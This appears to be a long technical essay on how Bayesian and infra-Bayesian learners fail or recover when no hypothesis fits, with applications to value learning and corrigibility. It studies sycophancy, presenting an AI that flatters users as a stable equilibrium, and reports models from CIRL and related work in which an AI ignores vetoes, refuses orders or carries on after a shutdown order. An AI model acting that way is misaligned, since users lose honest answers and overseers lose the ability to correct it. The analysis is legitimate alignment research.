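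*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies prediction when only part of a sequence follows a computable rule. In its main example, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program could produce. The full sequence may then be outside the hypothesis class, even though a child would soon learn to predict the even bits.

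Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff induction can learn to predict some bits of a sequence even if it cannot predict the rest. Suppose a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit, sometimes abstains, and is right whenever it predicts. Then, at the positions where the rule makes a prediction, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit converges to 1. This holds for the normalised version, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. Without the rescaling, some probability goes to programs that stop producing output, and the same paper showed that convergence can then fail even for bits that repeat the one before them.

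Whatever the odd bits contain, they cannot mislead this predictor about the even bits forever. This is good evidence that a Bayesian is not always helpless when the truth lies outside its hypotheses.

It may take a very long time, though. The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could find no public version of it. Their *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gives a different proof, which also bounds the errors. If a program of k bits produces the entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k, plus a constant. If the program describes only a rule within an otherwise arbitrary sequence, the squares of the errors still have a finite sum, but the bound on that sum grows slightly faster than 4^k. For k = 20, 0.69k is about 14 and 4^k is about a trillion. The unsquared errors may have no finite sum, although they accumulate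 very slowly.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound is necessary in general. But they have a bound polynomial in k for a learner that must label arbitrary inputs, such as films as colour or black-and-white, if the correct labels follow a rule that runs within a fixed time limit.

Noisy patterns are harder. Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.8. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that they do for a version of Solomonoff induction whose programs can consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

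The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that forecasts 0.8 at every even bit and copies the predictor's forecast at every odd bit. The oracle puts this hypothesis in the predictor's class, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a fixed amount. The two agree on the odd bits, so any difference comes from the even bits, and a lasting disagreement there would eventually push the difference past that amount. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such hypothesis in its class because its own forecasts are too hard to compute. Kusum notes that the question is still open for the ordinary predictor.

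No real computer can run either of these predictors, and Putnam showed that any computable substitute will miss some computable pattern. The theorems about these predictors also cover only prediction. An agent that has to act can go wrong even when its predictions are good, because it will act on a promise that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of being true, as long as the promised reward is worth more than a hundred times what it gives up.

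### Omega chooses the question

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with a clever opponent instead of the strange prior. Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem, has two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is yes with probability one half, independently of the other. Omega asks Bob one of the questions, and Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. If he bets, he gains 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

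Bob makes the usual assumption that his bet has no influence on the answer. He also sees no connection between his bets and Omega's choice of question. A bet then seems to be worth

0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05,

so he bets. But Omega knows both answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both with probability 1/4. In every other case Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. Bob's actual average is

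0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Over 1,000 rounds with fresh questions he expects to gain 50 and instead loses about 475.

The post calls this a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that look fair one at a time but guarantee a loss overall. The term is a bit strong for this example, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and his losses come partly from betting against someone who knows more than he does. The example also requires Omega to predict any coin that Bob tosses. If Bob hears the question and then bets according to a toss that Omega couldn't foresee, he is right half the time and makes an average of 0.05 a round.

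Some kinds of learning don't help against a perfect Omega. If Bob always bets on yes, the answer to the question he hears is no three times out of four. If he instead tracks how often the answer is yes, he will soon start betting on no, and then Omega will start asking questions whose answer is yes.

Bob can escape by admitting that the outcome may depend on his bets. A crude hypothesis is enough: "whenever I bet, I win a quarter of the time." If he gives this a probability of q, and otherwise believes the game is fair, a bet is worth

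0.05 × (1 − q) − 0.475 × q,

which is positive only if q is below 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. Suppose q starts at 1 percent. Bob bets at first, and each loss multiplies the odds of the crude hypothesis by 1.5 while each win halves them. He will typically stop after about 20 rounds, having lost nine or ten units. That is cheap compared with losing forever, so the example is devastating only for a Bob who gives this kind of dependence no probability at all.

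The drawback is that Bob now has to believe something odd about cause and effect. Taken literally, the crude hypothesis might mean that betting on yes makes the answer more likely to be no. If one of the questions is whether Bob's house will flood, he should then bet on a flood to prevent it.

The accurate explanation is that Bob's bets affect only which question Omega asks. But Omega asks before Bob bets, so ordinary hypotheses can't express this, for the same reason that they can't describe Newcomb's problem. Bob would need hypotheses about how Omega responds to his whole policy. (Infra-Bayesianism lets him leave Omega's rule unspecified and plan for the worst, in which case he declines to bet.)

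### Where misspecified learners settle

Economists have a general theory of learners whose hypotheses are all false and whose actions shape the data they see. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) defined an equilibrium in which the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data its actions produce at least as well as any other hypothesis it considers. They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the hypothesis assigns it. They showed that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

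*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) sharpened the result for a single agent. If several hypotheses fit equally well, an action can be the long-run outcome only if it is a best choice under all of them. This is true however much the agent cares about the future. But the agent's behaviour may cycle instead of converging.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems that flatter their users. In its model, an AI either agrees with the user or honestly corrects them, and the user either approves or doesn't. Suppose that users approve of 60 percent of the agreeable answers and 80 percent of the honest ones. Honesty is then the better policy even for an AI that only wants approval. But the AI believes that agreement wins approval with some probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ is right,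 because 0.6 and 0.8 don't add up to one.

If the AI agrees in a share s of its answers, the best-fitting value is

θ = 0.6 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s).

An AI that always agrees with users arrives at θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An AI that is always honest arrives at θ = 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviors are Berk–Nash equilibria, but the AI that always agrees wins 20 percentage points less approval than it would by being honest, for as long as it runs. If users approve of fewer than half of the agreeing answers and fewer than half of the honest ones, neither action is an equilibrium and the AI can switch back and forth.

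This problem is different from a lack of exploration. The agent that never pressed button B had no data about B, and some trial presses would have corrected its mistake. Here the AI can give an honest answer one time in ten, see that users approve of 80 percent of those answers, and still arrive at θ = 0.56 and prefer to agree. Its best-fitting belief favours honesty only if it answers honestly more than a quarter of the time.

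Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behave as the theory predicts. But it is an assumption that any of those models holds a belief as crude as a single number, and an AI that could represent the two approval rates separately would soon learn that honesty is the better strategy. Still, this is the least contrived of these failures, because it requires only an agent whose picture of what people want is too simple, without any special trigger or deceiver.

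## How value learning fails when the human fits none of the agent's models

Mistakes like the flattering AI's matter a lot for alignment, because one popular plan is to have an AI infer what people want from what they do. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it.

The learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people take better actions more often:

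P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value).

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best one. If action A is worth one unit more than action B and β is ln 4, or about 1.39, they pick A 80 percent of the time.

### A habit that looks like a preference

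Suppose a person wants to spend their evenings reading (A), but out of habit they read on only 40 percent of evenings and scroll through their phone (B) on the rest. The learner has two hypotheses, that the person wants A or that they want B, and it starts with even odds. It assumes that choices match wants 80 percent of the time. Each evening of reading therefore multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each evening on the phone divides them by 4. Since ln 4 is 1.386, the log-odds move toward B by an average of

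0.6 × 1.386 − 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.277

per evening. After 50 evenings, typically 20 with a book and 30 with the phone, the learner favours B by 4^10, or about a million to one. After 100 evenings it favours B by a trillion to one.

Both hypotheses are false, since the person follows neither an 80/20 pattern nor a 20/80 one. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it favors B, which is less wrong. It doesn't check whether B fits the data well. A statistician would notice the poor fit, because someone who wanted B would be on the phone for about 40 evenings out of 50, give or take three, and this person was on the phone for 30.

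Letting the learner estimate β as well doesn't help much. The best version of "wants B" then predicts the phone on 60 percent of evenings, which is the true rate, while the best version of "wants A" has β = 0 and predicts 50 percent. The log-odds still move toward B by about 0.02 per evening, so the learner takes roughly 690 evenings to become as sure of its mistake as it was after 50 with β fixed.

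Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and the standard method assumes that these choices follow the two-option version of the Boltzmann rule. If raters pick the more flattering answer 60 percent of the time, even though on reflection they would want the honest one, the method gives the flattering answer the higher reward. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes this result more certain.

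### Which errors are harmless

A learner with a wrong model of people can still infer the right goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this happens for a learner with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward. Provided people take every action at least occasionally, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the right best policies if and only if people's best actions are always their most likely ones. The exact probabilities don't otherwise matter. For example, if someone chooses each evening between reading and a worse option, the learner finds such a reward when the person reads on 51 percent of evenings, but not when the person reads on 40 percent.

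If the learner must rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, the model can be wrong only about β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result in a longer treatment. A learner that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

The learner also has to know how much people discount the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred goal can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated goal would be. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to. They measured the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, where the goals rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated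 goals are about 0.5 apart. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct goal.

A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose a loan gives a person 1,000 units of reward now and costs them 1,053 units next year. Someone who counts next year's rewards at 0.95 of their size is indifferent to it, since 0.95 × 1,053 is about 1,000. A learner that assumes 0.96 sees the indifference and infers that next year's cost is 1,000/0.96, or about 1,042. If an AI later uses this inferred cost with the correct rate of 0.95, each loan seems to be worth

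1,000 − 0.95 × 1,042 ≈ 10.

If everything else the person cares about is worth only a unit or two, the AI will do little but borrow on their behalf. A smaller error in the discount rate does the same damage if the loans are larger.

This requires an unusual goal, with huge gains and losses that almost cancel. The theorem is about the worst case, so one such goal is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such goals in advance might restore a guarantee. That would be another assumption of realizability because, as they point out, the true goal would have to be among those that remain.

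They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred goal. Someone who reads on 50.1 percent of evenings is hard to tell apart from someone who reads on 49.9 percent, but the Boltzmann rule gives them opposite preferences. Confusing them matters little if both are nearly indifferent, but it matters a lot if they care a great deal and choose carelessly, which could produce the same near-random choices.

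### What happens with a better model of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They begin with a negative theorem of their own, which applies when actions are continuous. For any data and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible human for whom the model stays within that limit but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong.

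Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around one particular number. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. Suppose the particular number is 0.9 and the learner sees the person pick it. The learner infers that the person prefers high numbers, but the pick is strong evidence that they prefer low ones. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's deviation from the model has to fall exactly where the data are.

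Their positive theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It implies, roughly, that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the model's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The reader with the phone habit isn't a counterexample, because a model that predicts reading 80 percent of the time when the truth is 40 percent has a divergence of 0.38, which isn't small.

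The theorem's guarantee can be weak, as a numerical example shows. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true rate of 0.89 and an assumed rate of 0.9, the bound allows a divergence of up to 7.3. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a larger one further off, past lava, while each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. Some of these people underestimated that risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where a pilot was trying to land. Ten real people played a version of the game and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers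 trained a program to imitate the players' pooled data, used it as the human pilot, and moved the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. In every experiment, the error in the inferred goal shrank as the model improved, without any sudden large mistakes.

In all of these tests the unknown goal was a single number, such as the position of a landing pad, so the tests could hardly include the strange goals in Skalse and Abate's proofs. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can have very similar numbers but rank policies in opposite order. The experiments are good evidence that better models of people help when we already know roughly what those people are trying to do, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has to learn everything a person cares about.

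### Why a confident learner ignores correction

An AI's wrong guess about a person's goals is much less dangerous if the person can correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason to expect that they can. An AI that is uncertain about a person's goals has an incentive to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision gives it information about those goals.

Suppose an AI thinks a plan is worth +10 to someone with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person knows which. Going ahead regardless is worth 20p − 10 on average. Letting the person veto the plan is worth 10p, which is 10 × (1 − p) more. At p = 0.5 that advantage is 5 units, but at p = 0.999999 it is 0.00001. If the person also vetoes one good plan in a hundred by mistake, the AI expects to do better by ignoring vetoes once p is above about 99 percent.

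This would be reasonable if p were right. But after watching someone use their phone for 30 evenings out of 50, the learner puts odds of about 1,049,000 to one on something false. If the person now says, "I'd rather be reading," and the learner treats this as one more signal that is right 80 percent of the time, the odds drop to about 262,000 to one. The person would have to say it ten times to bring the odds back to even. After 100 evenings, they would have to say it twenty times.

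In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off in a model where a person gives a robot orders that it may refuse. They proved that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is correct, an ideal robot that infers the person's goals does better than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that the person might care about, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders to take the best action.

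They also found that a robot whose model lacks some of these features is less obedient than it should be. For example, a self-driving car might think its owner cares only about speed and comfort. Of its three routes, one is poor on both, one is average and one is good. The owner asks for the average route because it passes a pharmacy. No weighting of speed and comfort makes that route the best, so the car never takes it, however often the owner asks.

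Carey (2017) gives a starker case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to serve a person whose goals it has to learn. Carey's AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty AI values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person advises. If the person then tells it to shut down, it carries on, because shutting down is worth only 0.

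The faulty AI loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does. If the AI is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe option and then ordering a shutdown. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works, the faulty version will do so.

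The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey thinks. Both sides can be right about the cases they study, because the theorem of Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct, whereas Carey's faulty AI has no correct hypothesis. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will follow shutdown requests if four conditions hold. Real people and AIs would have trouble meeting two of them: that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the AI knows everything the person has observed.

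### What a broader class repairs

Milli and colleagues found that a robot with extra, irrelevant features in its model is more obedient, and they recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few. They also suggest testing for missing features by checking whether the robot would obey its first order. A robot that uses the goal under which its orders are most probable should almost always obey that order, so if it would refuse, its model probably lacks a feature.

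A broader class helps the person with the phone habit too. Suppose we add the hypotheses "wants to read, but uses the phone on 60 percent of evenings" and "wants the phone, and uses it on 60 percent of evenings". After the 50 evenings, each is favoured by about 190 to one over the learner's previous top hypothesis. The two predict the same choices, so if they start equally probable, they stay that way. The learner is now uncertain about what the person wants, where before it was confidently wrong. When the person says they would rather be reading, that one statement moves the odds to four to one in favour of reading.

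Broadening the class enough to cover everything is much harder. Carey argues that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes some of what a model of a person would have to include. A cat may walk across the keyboard used to instruct the AI. People drink partly to make decisions they wouldn't make sober, and their values change between childhood and old age. Any list of hypotheses we could write down is likely to leave out something like this.

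### What behaviour cannot settle

The two 60 percent hypotheses raise a problem even when nothing is left out of the learner's class. The true hypothesis is now in the class with substantial prior probability, so the setting is realizable, and the learner will predict the person's evenings as well as anyone could. But it can't learn whether they want to read, however many evenings it observes.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any behaviour is consistent with many pairs of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A chess player's moves might be a skilled attempt to win, a terrible attempt to lose, or the result of wanting nothing except to make exactly those moves. A preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the right pair, because such perverse pairs are about as simple as the simplest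 pair that fits the behaviour. As Skalse and Abate summarize the result, a learner that favours the simplest combination of goal and model of behaviour can't recover both from a single set of data.

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour can't reveal goals. She proposes scoring each possible goal by a difference:

length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the agent does − length of the goal's description.

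(The full version also subtracts the length of a description of the agent's prior.) Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe winning at chess and at least 10,000 bits to write a program that wins as often as our player. The goal of winning then scores at least 9,800. The goal of making exactly the player's moves takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so it scores about zero. The goal of losing scores no higher, since a very short program can lose at least as often as a good player does.

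This is a plausible reason to reject perverse explanations of a capable agent's behavior, but it isn't yet a method for inferring human goals. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's goal would be essentially unique. She has since accepted that the conjecture is false as first stated, though other versions might hold. She also expects exact inference only for agents with an unlimited score. People have finite scores, and she acknowledges that errors in inferring their goals might cancel the benefit of pursuing those goals more effectively.

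A sequence of evenings is also too simple for the score to reveal much about the person's goal. A program that picks the phone 60 percent of the time is very short, so attributing either goal to the person explains little. If the person starts leaving the phone in another room, that is better evidence that they want to read. Kosoy likewise says that we recognize our irrational behaviour as irrational and usually change it once we learn about it. So part of the difficulty is finding informative evidence, which adding hypotheses won't solve.

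### How much must we assume about the user?

Kosoy's protocols rely on limited assumptions about the user instead of a full model of how people choose. One assumption is that the user's best action is always their most likely one. An AI could then learn what is best from what the user does most often. Skalse and Abate found the same condition for the Boltzmann model, and it doesn't hold for anyone with a strong enough bad habit.

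*Delegative reinforcement learning* assumes less. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which includes Kosoy's replies, describes a setup in which the AI and the user can take the same actions, for example by pressing keys on a shared keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. It takes only actions that it is fairly confident the user might take in that situation, and it hands over control less often as it learns. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this method, assuming that the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap.

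The person with the phone habit meets the first half of this assumption. They read on 40 percent of evenings, so they have a more than 99 percent chance of reading at least once in ten evenings. The AI learns what is good from rewards, so it doesn't treat the more frequent choice as the better one. But the second half is too strong for real people, who sometimes drive drunk or sign contracts that ruin them. Someone with a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous mistake each day has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in a thousand days.

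Kosoy's 2021 Hippocratic proposal drops the requirement that the user avoid traps. It holds that an AI shouldn't make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user carried on alone. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail at their task within the next hour, day or month without further help. These reports must be *well calibrated*, meaning that things the user calls 1 percent likely happen about 1 percent of the time.

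The AI learns to predict what the user will do and how the reports will change afterwards. To choose a course of action for the next hour, it might sample five things the user would plausibly do and take the one it predicts will lead to the best later reports. If the user has a 1 percent chance of hitting a trap in that hour, the chance that at least one of the five samples contains the trap is just under 5 percent. The AI acts only if the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. Suppose the user alone would succeed half the time if they avoid the trap, for an overall chance of 0.99 × 0.5, or about 50 percent. If the AI's choice would raise the success rate without the trap to 60 percent, the overall chance is at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 percent, and the AI acts. If it would raise that rate only to 51 percent, the overall chance could be as low as 48 percent, and the AI leaves the user in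 control.

A user with terrible habits can still be well calibrated, since they may know that they'll pick up the phone tonight and regret it. The Hippocratic assumption is therefore the most realistic of the three for familiar tasks where people soon find out whether they were right. It is less realistic for long projects that a person attempts only once, and Hong and colleagues list optimism among the well-documented human biases. If the user reports a 1 percent risk of disaster and the true risk is 10 percent, five samples raise the true risk to as much as 41 percent.

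The Hippocratic AI also has to predict the user's actions and reports. Its predictions needn't be exact, but the proof requires a limit on how wrong they can be. The bound for delegative learning grows with the number of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. If people are too complex for any of the AI's hypotheses about them to be true, the Hippocratic proposal needs a limit on error that holds without that assumption.

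## Guarantees that hold when no hypothesis is true

In pure prediction, a Bayesian's total loss is guaranteed to stay close to that of its best hypothesis, even if every hypothesis is false. An agent that acts on the world needs a stronger guarantee. It might get one by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world, since a partial description can be true even when every complete description the agent considers is false. Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism on this idea. The strength of its guarantees also bears on whether non-realizability is the central obstacle. If they are weak even though the agent no longer needs a complete true hypothesis, there must be another obstacle too.

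### Laws and worst-case planning

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a *law*, can describe part of how the world behaves without describing the rest. For every situation and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next and leaves open which of them applies. One law for the two-button machine is that A pays exactly half the time and B pays at least 80 percent of the time. The machine satisfies this law whether B's rate stays at 90 percent, drifts between 80 and 100 percent, or depends on earlier presses within that range.

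To plan under a law, the agent imagines an opponent, called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the permitted distributions that will hurt the agent most over its lifetime. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. Under the law above, Murphy would make B pay 80 percent of the time, which still beats A. The theory also requires each set to be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory under Kosoy, explains in *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* that this doesn't change the agent's choice, because a mixture is never worse than the worst distribution in it.

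*Infra-Bayesian regret* under a law is

worst-case loss of the agent's policy − smallest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve.

Infra-Bayesian regret is easier to keep low than ordinary regret. Suppose B pays 90 percent of the time, but the agent's only law is that A pays half the time and B may do anything. If the agent always presses A, it earns 500 coins in 1,000 rounds, and no policy can guarantee more under that law. The agent's infra-Bayesian regret is therefore zero, although its ordinary regret is 400. If its class also contains the law that B pays at least 80 percent of the time, both laws are true, and an agent with low regret under both has to earn about 800 coins. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the general point that such an agent does at least about as well as the most optimistic true law guarantees.

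### How a law rules out the square-free failure

An agent can learn every environment with finitely many hidden states and still choose the bad action Y forever when its observations follow the square-free sequence. In the earlier example, Y added a loss of 1 per round and the observations added none. The single law "anything can happen" is enough to fix that version. Under this law, Murphy gives up nothing by showing the square-free sequence, so a policy that responds to it with Y has a regret of 1. An agent that has learned the law therefore can't choose Y forever on that sequence.

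The fix takes more work if the agent's loss depends on the observations. Suppose that each 1 adds 10 to the loss. About 60.8 percent of whole numbers are square-free, so the sequence produces an average loss of 6.08 per round, and Y brings the total to 7.08. But if anything can happen, Murphy can do more harm by showing only 1s, which produces a loss of 10 per round. He has no reason to set off the flaw, so it adds nothing to the agent's worst case.

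We can now add the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the rest can be anything". The square-free sequence obeys it, and a machine that can count to 36 can keep track of it. Under this law, Murphy can show a 1 in at most two thirds (3/4 × 8/9) of the positions, so an agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 per round. The flawed policy still loses 7.08 per round if Murphy shows the square-free sequence. Its regret is at least 0.41 per round however patient the agent is, so no policy that has learned this law can have the flaw.

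The outcome depends on the share of positions that the law leaves free but the square-free sequence fills with a 0, which is 2/3 − 0.608, or a little over 0.058. Murphy gives up about 0.59 per round by showing 0s there and gains 1 by provoking Y. If the law fixed only every fourth bit, he would have to give up 1.42 to gain 1, and the flaw would remain. It would also remain under the law about fourth and ninth bits if the agent lost 20 instead of 10 for each 1, and the agent would then need a law that fixes every twenty-fifth bit too. So a law has to explain most of the agent's good luck, though not the whole pattern, and how much it has to explain depends on the stakes.

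The guarantee also covers only the agent's total loss. Matolcsi considers an agent that has to guess each bit and sees a 0 in every fourth place. If it has learned the law about fourth bits, it will get at least a quarter of its guesses right in the long run, but not necessarily its guesses about the fourth bits. On the square-free sequence, it could guess 1 every time and be right 61 percent of the time but wrong on every fourth bit. Matolcsi is only moderately satisfied with this. Kosoy replied that an agent's overall success is what counts, and that a wrong guess about one bit might make other bits easier to guess.

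### Refusing Omega's bets

Laws handle Omega well, who asks Bob whichever question he will get wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* replaces Bob with Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian. Her law assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of answers and does not constrain how Omega chooses the question.

Suppose Ingrid plans to bet on yes whatever the question. The worst permitted rule is to ask a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. She then wins only if both answers are yes, and she averages −0.475 per round, the same as Bob. For every other fixed pair of bets, some permitted rule produces the same average loss. Declining is worth 0 under every rule, so she declines. She does so from the first round and without believing anything false, whereas Bob could stop losing only after he had lost some money and adopted a strange belief about cause and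 effect.

The post's conclusion that betting always has a negative worst case is true only of fixed bets. Ingrid, like Bob, would earn 0.05 a round if she chose her bets with a coin toss that Omega couldn't foresee. She would earn this under every permitted rule, so under worst-case planning she should bet if she has such a coin.

If she has no such coin and Omega is in fact choosing questions at random, her caution makes her forgo about 50 units over 1,000 rounds. She could avoid most of this loss by adding a second law, under which the choice is random. Low regret under that law would require her to place an occasional trial bet and keep betting if those bets paid off.

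### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

As with ordinary hypotheses, an agent learns a class of laws if its regret under each of them falls to zero as it becomes more patient. The simplest laws are *infra-bandits*, in which the permitted distributions depend only on the current action. Every class of infra-bandits is learnable. The agent can learn by usually taking the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often, without ever stopping.

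This works because a law bounds the average loss that Murphy can cause for each action. If the agent's preferred action starts to lose more on average than the lowest of these bounds, the action with that bound will soon have the better record, and the agent will switch to it. Murphy can mislead the agent for a while by assigning low losses, but he can't keep the agent's average loss above the lowest bound for long.

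Kosoy also proved that agents can learn laws with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes traps, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve. An ordinary environment is a law that permits only one distribution at a time, so an agent still can't learn the pair of machines on which the first press determines everything that follows.

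These theorems show that an agent will eventually learn, but not how fast. Appel and Kosoy prove rates of learning. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of probability distributions. Those people may also react to what the robot did earlier.

In the setting closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent goes through T episodes of H steps each. The world has S states and A possible actions, and it returns to its starting state after every episode, so no mistake has lasting consequences. Appel and Kosoy also assume that the law permits at least one way for the world to behave in which the expected reward still to come never exceeds 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

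H × √(S³ × A × T).

The best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). If T becomes 64 times larger, the new bound on regret per episode falls to an eighth of what it was, and the old bound falls to a quarter.

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against what the law guarantees. They have good reason not to measure it against the best action in hindsight, because an earlier theorem shows that, for some worlds of this kind, such regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

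They also improve a bound for *robust linear bandits*, where Z adjustable numbers describe a law and each episode is a single action. The new regret bound grows in proportion to Z, whereas Kosoy's previous bound grew with Z². Unlike bounds in the classical theory, this one depends on the geometry of the laws as well as their number of dimensions, as *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* explains. The bound becomes very weak if a law's set of distributions meets the edge of the space of all distributions at a narrow angle.

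The algorithm behind these results makes its forecasts using a kind of betting market. Each law has a simulated bettor who makes money if the law is true and the forecasts depart from it. Another bettor makes money whenever the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so none of them can keep winning. The forecasts must therefore come to agree with every true law without being too optimistic about reward. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announces the results, compares this method to logical induction, another response to the fact that a reasoner can't compute everything.

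The rates are progress, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so nobody can run it on a large problem. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T. Their bounds also don't show which laws a robot would need in a real house.

### The first experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems with no states to move between. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when each of its sets contains a single distribution, and the two agents' results matched on four two-armed bandits.

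In Aryal and colleagues' next test, arm 1 pays between 30 and 70 percent of the time and arm 2 between 40 and 80 percent, and the rates may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because that guarantees a payout rate of at least 40 percent. It does so even if arm 1 has paid more for a long time, since whoever sets the rates might be luring it into switching. In the worst case, it beats classical agents that are each certain of one extreme pair of rates. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also choose arm 2.

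Another experiment adds the risk of a large loss. One arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70 percent arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1 percent per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

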